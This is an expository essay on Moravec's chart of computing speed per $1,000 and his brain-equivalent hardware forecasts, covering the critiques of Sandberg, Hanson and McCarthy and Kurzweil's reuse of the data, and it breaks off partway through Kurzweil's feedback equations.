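# Moravec's chart of computing power per thousand dollars and Kurzweil's use of it

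## What Moravec's chart measures and how it differs from Moore's law

In the late 1990s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, published a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 had bought since 1900. He extended the trend to the 2020s, when he expected cheap machines to have the computing power of a human brain. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil drew on the same data for his own charts, which became the main quantitative evidence in his books for accelerating technological growth. The chart only records machines and prices. The forecast also depends on the trend continuing and on computing speed being the main thing that machines lack.

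Moravec's 1998 chart, titled *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* in his book *Robot*, has a point for each of about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The height of a point is the machine's speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per $1,000 of its price. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios, and the step from 1 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to a million. On this scale, a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval rises the same distance every year and traces a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. If the doubling time shrinks, the line bends upward, as Moravec's points do, which is why he calls the growth faster than exponential.

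The points also scatter, because in any one year some computers were much better value than others. The scatter narrows in the 1990s, which Moravec thought was probably because stiffer competition drove poor performers off the market sooner.

### How Moravec made it

Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was trying to get a PDP-10 mainframe to interpret stereoscopic images, and he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that the machine was far too slow even for that. In 1974 he charted the cost of a single transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. A hundredfold fall every ten years is a halving about every 18 months. This first chart did not include speed. Later in the decade, in the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued from the development of electronics that computers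 could close a millionfold gap with nervous systems within ten years.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec plotted the cost of computing rather than of transistors, and his forecast was for a $10,000 machine. In the 1990s he updated the chart for *Robot* and lowered the target machine's price to $1,000. The points for 1987 to 1994 came from Richard Wallace's 1994 computer architecture class at New York University. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a web preview of the *Robot* chapter, linked to the data behind the curve. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), a journal article, reprinted the chart with the data in an appendix. The chart saw renewed use largely because the open data file let other people recompute it.

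### One unit for a hand-cranked calculator and a Pentium

An instruction is one elementary order to a processor, such as adding two numbers or moving a number from one place to another. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, equates it with work like adding two ten-digit numbers. For a modern processor, speed in MIPS is the clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles each instruction takes, divided by a million. A mechanical calculator has neither a clock nor instructions, so Moravec needed something more general. He found it in a formula from *Mind Children*, which the economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, sets out as follows:

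computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The idea, from information theory, is to measure a machine's power by how much information it delivers per second. The first bracket estimates how many bits one operation yields. Longer numbers ("words") raise this estimate. A larger memory also raises it, but only slightly, because doubling the memory adds one bit. The second bracket is the average time an operation takes if the machine does seven additions for every multiplication. Nordhaus's two earlier drafts give word length full weight instead of half, which always changes the result by less than a factor of two.

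The formula's advantage is that its inputs are available for virtually every computer back to 1940 and for many earlier calculators. But it doesn't measure anything a computer does besides arithmetic, or any gain from better software.

For recent machines, Moravec dropped the formula and converted standard benchmark scores to MIPS. These benchmarks time a computer on a set of sample programs. One point on Spec92 counts as 1 MIPS, one on Spec95 as 40 MIPS, and one on MacBench as 0.66 MIPS. A PC that scores 4.5 on Spec95 therefore counts as 180 MIPS on the chart. A common reference point for such scales is the VAX 11-780, a late-1970s minicomputer conventionally rated at 1 MIPS.

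The Monroe Calculator of 1911 illustrates the early end of the chart. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), a draft that draws heavily on Moravec's file, lists it at 30 seconds per addition and 100 seconds per multiplication, so the average operation takes (7 × 30 + 100) ÷ 8, or 38.75 seconds. The draft lists 24 bytes of memory but no word length. A word of 24 bits, about seven decimal digits, reproduces the listed speed. The first bracket comes to 6 + 4.6 + 12 = 22.6 bits, and 22.6 ÷ 38.75 is 0.58 bits per second. Nordhaus equates 20 million bits per second with 1 MIPS, so the Monroe ran at 0.000000029 MIPS. At a price of $611, that is 0.000000048 MIPS per $1,000, or one instruction every 21 seconds.

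A 1996 Pentium PC delivered 179 MIPS for $2,080, or 86 MIPS per $1,000. The two machines' figures per $1,000 differ by a factor of about 1.8 billion, which is 31 doublings in 85 years, or one every two years and nine months on average. The table gives the same measure for four more of the machines that Nordhaus lists.

| Machine | Year | Speed (MIPS) | Price | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
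| Monroe Calculator | 1911 | 0.000000029 | $611 | 0.000000048 |
| Bell Calculator Model 1 | 1940 | 0.0000033 | $233,000 | 0.000000014 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | 0.0030 | $5.6 million | 0.00000052 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 157 | $28.6 million | 0.0055 |
| Apple II | 1977 | 0.080 | $3,500 | 0.023 |
| Pentium PC | 1996 | 179 | $2,080 | 86 |

A much faster computer can have only moderately better price-performance (speed per unit of money), or even worse. ENIAC, the early electronic computer, was about 100,000 times as fast as the Monroe but gave only eleven times as much speed per dollar. The Cray-1 supercomputer was nearly 2,000 times as fast as the Apple II home computer, but the Apple II gave four times as much speed per dollar.

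The prices in Nordhaus's "current dollars" column appear to be in 1998 dollars, which is how he labels capital cost in his summary table. A Sun-3 workstation that Moravec prices at about $10,000 is listed at $14,900, and the difference is roughly the rise in American consumer prices between 1986 and 1998. Moravec's caption to the chart gives no base year. He also divides by the price of the machine alone, which leaves out operating costs such as the wage of the clerk who turned the Monroe's crank. Nordhaus included operating costs in his own calculations because they were a substantial part of the total for many older machines.

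The early points on Moravec's chart are not very reliable. Nordhaus (2002), in a second draft of *The Progress of Computing*, reports that Moravec's data came with little documentation and that some of it was inaccurate. He and a helper traced at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. The Monroe and the Bell calculator are both among the other eight. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Because the chart's gridlines are a thousandfold apart, that difference moves a point by only about a sixth of a division. This hardly affects the overall rise, but it matters a good deal when estimating a growth rate from the sparse points before 1940.

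Anders Sandberg raised a different objection, which applies to the late points, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others. He argued that MIPS depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and on the design of the processor, because some designs need more instructions than others for the same job. Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation, and that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two. Sandberg accepted MIPS for lack of a better measure, provided that people treated the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. That precision seems good enough for a curve that spans more than nine orders of magnitude.

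### The doubling times

According to Moravec, better mechanical and electromechanical calculators made calculation a thousand times faster than working by hand between 1900 and 1940. From 1940 to 1980, the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold. He says it then doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

Dividing the number of years by the number of doublings gives comparable doubling times for the earlier periods. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which over 40 years is one every four years. A millionfold increase in the same length of time is about twenty doublings, or one every two years, which agrees with Moravec's statement that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war. The doubling time therefore fell from four years to two years, then to 18 months and 12 months. Growth whose doubling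 time keeps shrinking is called superexponential. Sandberg tried to fit the data to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and reported that it seemed to be "just superexponential".

The four-year figure is less comparable to the others in that sequence, because Moravec's thousandfold gain is in speed, starting from a person with a pencil, while his millionfold gain is in computation per dollar. Speed can rise while computation per dollar falls. Of the two machines at the top of the table, the Bell calculator of 1940 was over a hundred times as fast as the Monroe but cost nearly 400 times as much, so it did less computation per dollar. Two poorly documented machines are weak evidence, but Nordhaus's larger data set also shows only slow progress before the war.

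The table's data after 1940 support Moravec. From the Bell calculator to the Apple II, computing per dollar rose by a factor of 1.6 million in 37 years, doubling every 22 months. From the Apple II to the Pentium, it doubled about every 19 months. The 12-month doubling time is based on less than a decade of machines, and Moravec stated it cautiously in 1998, writing that performance "seems to be" doubling at that rate.

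He attributes the speed-up in the 1980s as much to markets as to physics. Microcomputers reached ordinary consumers, and competition grew. Engineers began to design computers on cheap workstations, so each generation of machines helped produce the next one sooner. The time to bring out a new generation fell from two years at the start of the decade to under nine months.

### Moore's law

Moravec's curve resembles Moore's law but measures something different. People often treat it as another graph of Moore's law, and Moravec himself called a later version of the curve a "Moore's Law-type progression".

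Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten more years. In 1975 he revised the forecast, predicting that the number would double every year until about 1980 and every two years after that. The 18-month figure often attributed to Moore comes from David House, an Intel executive, who estimated that chip performance would double at that interval because transistors would become both more numerous and faster.

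Moore counted components, whereas Moravec measured work done. Moore's unit was the chip. Cost did enter his 1965 version, but only to pick out which chip to look at, namely the one on which each component came cheapest; Moravec divided by the price of a whole computer. If one ignores the rest of the machine and treats a computer as nothing but chips, the relation is simple:

MIPS per $1,000 = (components per chip) × (MIPS per component) × (chips per $1,000)

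Moore's law describes the first factor, and Moravec's chart measures the product of all three. Suppose components per chip double every two years. If the product doubles every 18 months, the other two factors together must double every six years. If the product doubles every year, as Moravec thought it did in the late 1990s, the other two together must double every two years, contributing as much as the first factor does.

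So the chart can keep rising after density stalls if engineers get more computation out of each component or manufacturers sell the chips for less. Moravec gave an example of manufacturers lowering prices. In 1996, newspapers and scientific magazines were worrying that a new chip plant cost nearly a billion dollars. He answered that less expensive plants could make the same circuits, but in smaller numbers and at a higher cost per circuit, and that the giant plants were a sign of fierce competition to bring prices down.

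Density can also keep growing while the chart flattens, if chipmakers raise their prices or if the extra transistors do little for the benchmark. A similar problem arose in the mid-2000s. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so designers could pack them closer and run them faster without overheating the chip. When that stopped being true, more transistors no longer automatically brought higher clock speeds.

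Moravec's chart also covers a longer period. Moore's law can't apply before the integrated circuit, which dates from 1958–59. The chart starts almost sixty years earlier, and over those years its machines went from gears to electrical relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. This is its great attraction for anyone who wants to extrapolate, because a limit on transistor size applies to only one technology, and the curve had already continued through several.

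Moravec relied on this argument, but his most detailed example does not quite support it, because it shows one technology lasting longer than its experts expected rather than a new one taking over. He recounts that in the mid-1970s, chips held about ten thousand components, with details approaching three micrometres, and experienced engineers wrote that progress would soon end. Light of a shorter wavelength, lower voltages and better insulation then solved the problems, and progress sped up. In 1998, his leading candidates for the next takeover were single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which researchers had demonstrated mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero.

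## How Moravec got from the chart to brain-equivalent machines

To get from a record of machines and prices to human-like machines in the 2020s, Moravec needed four premises:

1. The human brain does about as much work as a computer running at 100 million MIPS.
2. Human-like machines will make economic sense once their computing hardware costs about $1,000.
3. Computing speed per dollar will keep rising at something like its recent pace.
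4. AI improves as fast as researchers can get hold of faster computers.

The brain estimate, the price and the trend together give a date for cheap brain-equivalent hardware. Predicting when machines will be intelligent also requires the claim about AI research.

### 1. The brain's work equals about 100 million MIPS

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So:

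retina = 1,000,000 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he then scaled up by that factor and estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS.

These inputs are rough. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 Scientific American article, Moravec counted only the thin layer of the retina that processes images. That layer weighs 0.02 grams, so the ratio fell to 75,000 and his estimate for the brain came to 75 million MIPS, which he rounded back up to 100 million. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions and kept the total at 100 million MIPS. He called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

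Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is the speed at which an efficient program could match what the brain accomplishes. Simulating the brain's cells would take more. Divided among 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec granted is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed instead that a program can imitate what a cluster of a thousand neurons does as a whole. Paul Hughes, a commentator on the 1998 article, suggested that structures inside neurons might also compute and so add two orders of magnitude to the estimate. Moravec replied that he had measured the performance of the whole retina, which already includes the contribution of any mechanism inside its neurons.

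In the same peer commentary by Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg asked whether the retina is a fair sample, since it is flat, repetitive and highly optimised tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more. Moravec had no real answer, and said he would use another structure if he knew of a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his brain figure could be too high, because the retina has to be thin enough to be transparent and evolution may have packed it unusually tightly. It could also be too low, because brain tissue without that constraint may have evolved better designs.

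Sandberg also preferred to scale by neurons. The retina has about 100 million and the brain, by his count, 100 billion to a trillion, so the ratio is only 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a lower ratio gives a lower figure, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Moravec had used neuron count in *Mind Children* and got 10 million MIPS. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that evolution can build two small neurons with the resources needed for one twice the size, so it should get the most computation out of each unit of volume.

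Sandberg put the brain at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 100 trillion links. He then assumed 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal. Moravec didn't think that counting signals was useful: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." His own earlier estimate gives this view some support, because in the 1970s he had counted the brain's switching operations and got 1 million MIPS, a factor of 10,000 below Sandberg's result from much the same method.

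Moravec's one cross-check used memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so a computer with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS, which agrees with his estimate. The agreement is weak evidence because the ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient.

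### 2. Human-like machines become economic at about $1,000

The largest computers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec expected their successors to pass his estimate for the human brain within about a decade, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people are plentiful and physicists need the machine for simulations. In 2003, he noted that a computer that drives a vehicle replaces work worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

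This is a good argument against paying $20 million, but it doesn't show that the price must fall to $1,000. At Moravec's own $10 an hour, a driver who works 40 hours a week for three years earns about $62,000. A computer that did the same job would be worth buying at many times $1,000, even if the buyer also had to pay for electricity and a body.

Katja Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, put the threshold at about $1 million for a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour. The computer is worth that much only if it works more or less around the clock; on a 40-hour week, it would replace about $310,000 of wages. Her threshold is a thousand times Moravec's, which makes the date a little over a decade earlier at the rate she thought hardware prices were falling.

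David Villa had objected in 1998 that $20 million would be well spent just to prove that a brain-equivalent machine was possible, and that a bit more might buy one cleverer than people, which could then help to make cheaper ones. Moravec replied that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people with money believed in it. Computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with spending, so he was content to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

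His account of how robots would learn is harder to reconcile with the $1,000 figure. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) expected manufacturers to train programs at the factory on big computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot. They would then copy the finished programs into huge numbers of robots with modest processors. Speech recognition already worked this way. Developers trained the programs for months or years, and every customer got a trained copy.

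If so, the $1,000 limit applies only to the computer that runs the program. A $20 million supercomputer whose program goes into a million robots adds $20 to the cost of each. That gives companies a reason to buy large machines for AI long before a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000. Moravec left this out when he asked about the $20 million machine, because he assumed it would only ever replace one person. Training needs more speed, though. For a robot with 100 million MIPS, a factory computer a thousand times as powerful would run at 100 billion MIPS. If price rises in proportion to speed, the factory computer would cost about $1 million by the time the robot's computer costs $1,000, which is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a manufacturer.

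### 3. The price trend continues

In 1996, people worried not only about the cost of chip plants but also that electrons would leak out of ever-smaller transistors, wiring would crowd out the components, and chips would overheat. Moravec replied that prototypes in company laboratories already showed that existing techniques could deliver another decade of progress, up to chips with more than 100,000 MIPS.

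That evidence is specific, but 100,000 MIPS is only a thousandth of his figure for the brain. For the remaining factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, he relied on quantum devices that were still experimental and on the industry's record of solving such problems, writing that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

### Working out the date

In 1990 a low-end personal computer gave 1 MIPS for $1,000. The target, a brain's worth of computing for the same price, is 100 million times as much, so price-performance has to double about 26.6 times (log₂ 100,000,000). The table gives the year $1,000 buys that much computing at each of the doubling times Moravec reported for the decades after the war. The other columns use different estimates of the brain's computing power.

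| Doubling time | 10 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS | 1 billion MIPS | 10 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2043 | 2050 | 2056 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate equals 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by three to seven years. Sandberg's figure of 10 billion MIPS delays the date by seven to thirteen years. The choice between a doubling time of 12 months and one of 24 months moves it by 26 years. Because the growth rate on the chart changes over time, the forecast depends more on which period one extrapolates from than on the brain estimate derived from the retina.

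A later starting point narrows the range a little. The Pentium PC of 1996 gave 86 MIPS per $1,000, which leaves about 20 doublings, and the dates become 2016, 2026 and 2036. Moravec wrote in 1998 that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate", but he had just described that rate as one doubling a year, which leads to about 2016. He was similarly cautious in *Rise of the Robots*, which reported annual doubling in the 1990s but allowed 30 or 40 years to close a millionfold gap that annual doubling would close in 20. In 2000 he estimated that closing the same gap would take two or three decades. He seems to have been averaging over the recent past, though he didn't explain how.

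### How the forecast moved

Moravec recalled in 2004 that *Mind Children* had predicted 10 million MIPS in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. *Robot* predicted 100 million MIPS in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. This required 100 times as much computing power per dollar, or 6.6 more doublings. At one doubling every two years, that should have delayed the date by 13 years. The date hardly changed because the data from the 1990s had made the curve steeper.

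In *The Universal Robot*, an essay from between the two books, Moravec (1991) still used 10 million MIPS for the brain, assumed that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years, and expected sufficient hardware in less than fifty years. At that pace, a doubling every two years, computers would not have reached the higher target in *Robot* until about 2043. The steadiness of the 2030 date is therefore not evidence that it was robust, because two large revisions, to the target and to the growth rate, happened to cancel out.

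*Mind Children* also gave dates for brain-equivalent machines at other prices, before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. At a fixed price of $1,000, the target became ten times harder between the books, not a hundred times. The supercomputer date may also explain why an imaginary dialogue in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) has Moravec projecting strong AI for about 2010. But by the mid-1980s Moravec had come to doubt that anyone would devote a supercomputer to AI, so the dates for cheaper machines better reflect what he expected.

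### 4. AI progress follows affordable hardware

Computers had improved enormously since 1960 but AI had not, so it seemed odd to expect that better computers would produce intelligence. Moravec argued that AI researchers had not been using the better computers. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) lists what they could afford: $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Each delivered about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and the number of researchers grew, so the gains in price-performance went into more and cheaper machines.

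The account fits the chart. If the price of 1 MIPS fell from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $1,000 in 1990, computing power per dollar rose ten-thousandfold, doubling every 22 or 23 months.

By 1990 computers were cheap enough that researchers had no need for cheaper ones, so further improvements went into speed. AI programs typically had 30 MIPS of computing power by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec thought this extra speed led directly to better results. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared after they reached 100.

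Chess was Moravec's best case, because computer companies had lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the stall. Chess programs played very poorly in the 1950s but reached world-champion level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Moravec credited a few good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a human.

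Moravec also took the match as support for the retina estimate, because he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. It would have been about a third if the brain ran at 10 million MIPS, and about 1/3,000 at Sandberg's 10 billion, and neither is obviously wrong. The match is much better evidence that speed helps at chess than it is of the brain's computing power.

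#### The objection that speed was never the problem

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, had disputed the premise twenty years earlier. Moravec had argued for a millionfold increase in processing power in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and that existing computers might well be enough with the right programs. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

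McCarthy also proposed a test, based on the fact that a slow computer can do anything a fast one can if it has enough time and memory. Moravec estimated that fully processing one large picture should take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and that a newer machine would cut that to nine hours. If vision lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. This is a strong argument against the idea that the programs already existed and were merely slow. It is weaker against the premise as Moravec later stated it, because a programmer who waits two days for each result gets few chances to find the program's errors.

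In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson questioned the evidence that progress in AI depended on computing speed. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because speed seemed to limit progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on how much knowledge people had to encode. Hanson argued that a link between speed and progress in the fields they avoided didn't show that one existed in the fields they chose. Moravec replied that the pioneers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most of intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in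 extreme cases, but thought that computer power set the pace under current conditions.

Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, one could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec responded with a small model. He assumed that each researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a 100-MIPS workstation with support. Computing costs halve every year, the total computing budget stays at $100 million a year, and human-level AI arrives when a researcher's own computer reaches 100 million MIPS.

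| Researchers | Computing budget for each | Year in which AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

The model leaves out the salaries saved, but spending those on computers would at most double the budget and gain one more year. Giving the hardware to very few people would therefore save only about six years. Moravec said that many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he didn't believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in the time.

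This defence weakens the premise, because if ten researchers with adequate computers would fail, progress is also limited by the amount of human trial and error, and the model has no term for that. Hanson pointed this out and asked how many trials AI would take and how that number varied with the number of researchers. He noted that without such a term, and if adding workers had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

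Moravec later estimated the design work separately, by comparing robotics with evolution. In 2003 he judged that robots had advanced as far in about 20 years as animals had in 200 million, from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's. At that pace, matching the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry would take about 35 years, until the late 2030s. The estimate assumes that evolutionary time is a fair measure of engineering difficulty, and it extrapolates from only the simplest part of that evolution.

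Wlodzislaw Duch, another of the 1998 commentators, thought speed was necessary but only a small part of what machine intelligence required. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised logical inferences per second and had achieved little. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers thought. A human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, yet AI researchers had been trying to get it from computers he judged 100 million times too weak. In *Rise of the Robots* he said he would be proved wrong if robots still could not master particular human or animal skills after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain.

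## How Kurzweil adopted and changed the chart

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lists Moravec's data file and *Mind Children*, along with more than a dozen other references, in the source note for his main computing chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*. He lists both again in the note for a projection three pages later, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. He also prints Moravec's chart after his own and calls it a "similar chart" with a different but overlapping set of computers.

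An earlier version of Kurzweil's chart, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), drew on the same two sources. In the text around it, Kurzweil writes that several people noticed the trend in the 1980s, among them Moravec, David Waltz of the electronics company NEC, and himself.

Kurzweil wrote in 2003 that Moravec's analysis in turn included points from Kurzweil's chart, so the two curves don't independently confirm each other. They are also easy to confuse. In early 1999 a mailing list member described a chart from one of Kurzweil's talks, and the writer Damien Broderick guessed that it was Moravec's.

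### Fewer machines and a simpler unit

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known machines from 1900 to 1998, about a third of Moravec's number. He measured them in calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, in 1998 dollars. In the 1999 book's data table, each machine's speed is one divided by the seconds it takes to add, so a calculation means one addition. This measure leaves out memory and word length, which Moravec's formula included.

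This makes little difference to the speeds. For the six machines compared earlier, Kurzweil's speeds are within a factor of two of the ones that Nordhaus lists on Moravec's measure. The figures per $1,000 are also close, with one exception:

| Machine | Moravec's measure, from Nordhaus (instructions per second per $1,000) | Kurzweil (cps per $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Monroe Calculator, 1911 | 0.048 | 0.000058 |
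| Bell Calculator Model 1, 1940 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Cray-1, 1976–77 | 5,500 | 3,700 |
| Apple II, 1977 | 23,000 | 27,000 |
| Pentium PC, 1996 | 86 million | 48 million |

The Monroe figures differ by a factor of about 800 because of the price. Nordhaus lists $611, while Kurzweil lists $576,000, converted from $35,000 in 1911, which is an implausible price for a hand-cranked desk calculator. A price of $35 would convert to $576, close to Nordhaus's figure, so the price in Kurzweil's table is probably a thousand times too high.

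The error matters because the early part of the chart has few points. At $576, the Monroe would give 0.058 cps per $1,000, more than any of the three relay machines of 1939–41. Kurzweil's table implies that computing power per $1,000 doubled every two and a half years between the Monroe and BINAC, a vacuum-tube computer of 1949. With the lower price, it would have doubled every seven and a half years.

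The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi raised other objections to the data. He questioned the price Kurzweil's table gives for the IBM 7090, a mainframe listed at $3 million in 1959. He also questioned the entry for Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which is the chart's first point, at 1900, although Babbage designed it in the 1830s and never finished it. Tuomi was already a critic of loose talk about Moore's law, and Kling's *The Pessimist* quotes his view that most discussions of it "extend its scope far beyond available empirical evidence".

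In the notes to the 1999 book, Kurzweil defends the 1900 date as an estimate of when the engine's mechanical technology became feasible, judging by other mechanical devices of the period. The point is therefore a guess about a hypothetical machine, with a guessed price of $1 million, and should not be on a chart of what money bought. But removing it doesn't weaken the case for acceleration. Price-performance doubles every 3.7 years from the engine to the Zuse 2 relay computer of 1939, but only every 5.1 years if the calculation starts from the next machine, a Hollerith tabulator of 1908. This slower early growth makes the later growth look faster by comparison.

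The price of the 7090 matters less, because two machines of 1960, the IBM 1620 and the DEC PDP-1, differ a hundredfold in calculations per second per $1,000. Even a threefold error in the 7090's price would be small compared with that scatter.

### Five paradigms

Kurzweil's main addition was to divide the machines by technology. The 1999 chart has five mechanical machines, three with electrical relays, eleven with vacuum tubes, twelve with discrete transistors and eighteen with integrated circuits. He calls each technology a paradigm. Moore's law describes only the fifth, integrated circuits, so he argues, as Moravec did, that computing could keep growing after Moore's law ends.

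In Kurzweil's theory, each paradigm follows an S-curve. Progress starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the technology nears its limits, and at about that point the next paradigm takes over. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) attributed this timing to "research pressure". Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could go no further, then switched to the transistor, which already had a small market in radios. He expected Moore's law to end by about 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to become the sixth paradigm, with carbon nanotubes a likely candidate.

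The chart supports part of this. Computing per dollar kept rising as the technology changed, and the switch from relays to tubes shows up as a jump, from 0.046 cps per $1,000 for the Zuse 3 in 1941 to 5.3 for the British code-breaking machine Colossus in 1943.

The S-curves are much harder to find. Three relay machines from three consecutive years are too little evidence of a technology levelling off. Measured from ENIAC, the tube machines improve twentyfold in nine years, doubling about every two years with no sign of a limit. They seem to level off only when measured from Colossus, which was built for a single job. The best tube machine in 1955 was only three times as good value as Colossus. Kurzweil points to a visible succession of S-curves only in charts of other technologies.

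Four past changes of technology don't show that a fifth, to the sixth paradigm, will come on time. Each replacement already existed in some form when computer builders adopted it, and the chart includes only successful machines, so it can't show how often a search for a replacement fails. The case for the sixth paradigm has to rest on how far laboratory work has progressed. In 2005 Kurzweil pointed to single-molecule transistors and memory cells built from atoms, all of them proofs of concept.

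### From a nearly straight line to a double exponential

In 1999 Kurzweil fitted a fourth-order polynomial, which can bend several times, to the 49 points. He reported that "a straight line is close to what I got", with a slight upward bend. He thought the bend might reflect a second level of exponential growth, but offered ordinary exponential growth as the more conservative reading.

Two years later, Kurzweil (2001) was more definite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he again described a plot of 49 machines, but wrote that he "didn't get a straight line" and that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. He gave doubling times of three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year when he was writing.

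The recent doubling time depends heavily on which machines are compared. From the Apple II of 1977 to the Pentium II PC of 1998, the last machine in the 1999 table, price-performance doubles every 20 months. From the VAX 11-780 minicomputer of 1979 to the same PC, it doubles every 13 or 14 months. The VAX offered much less computing power per dollar than the Apple, and every machine in the table after 1980 is a personal computer, so part of the steepening comes from expensive kinds of machine dropping off the chart. Hal, another member of the 1999 mailing list, made a similar objection to Moravec's chart. He argued that the narrower scatter of the 1990s made growth look faster than it was, because only the top of a formerly wide band remained.

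### The feedback model

Kurzweil explains the acceleration by positive feedback, in which people use today's computers to design better ones. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), expresses this as equations. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and the c's are constants.

The model begins with two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

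V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to how much there already is, so the solution is an ordinary exponential:

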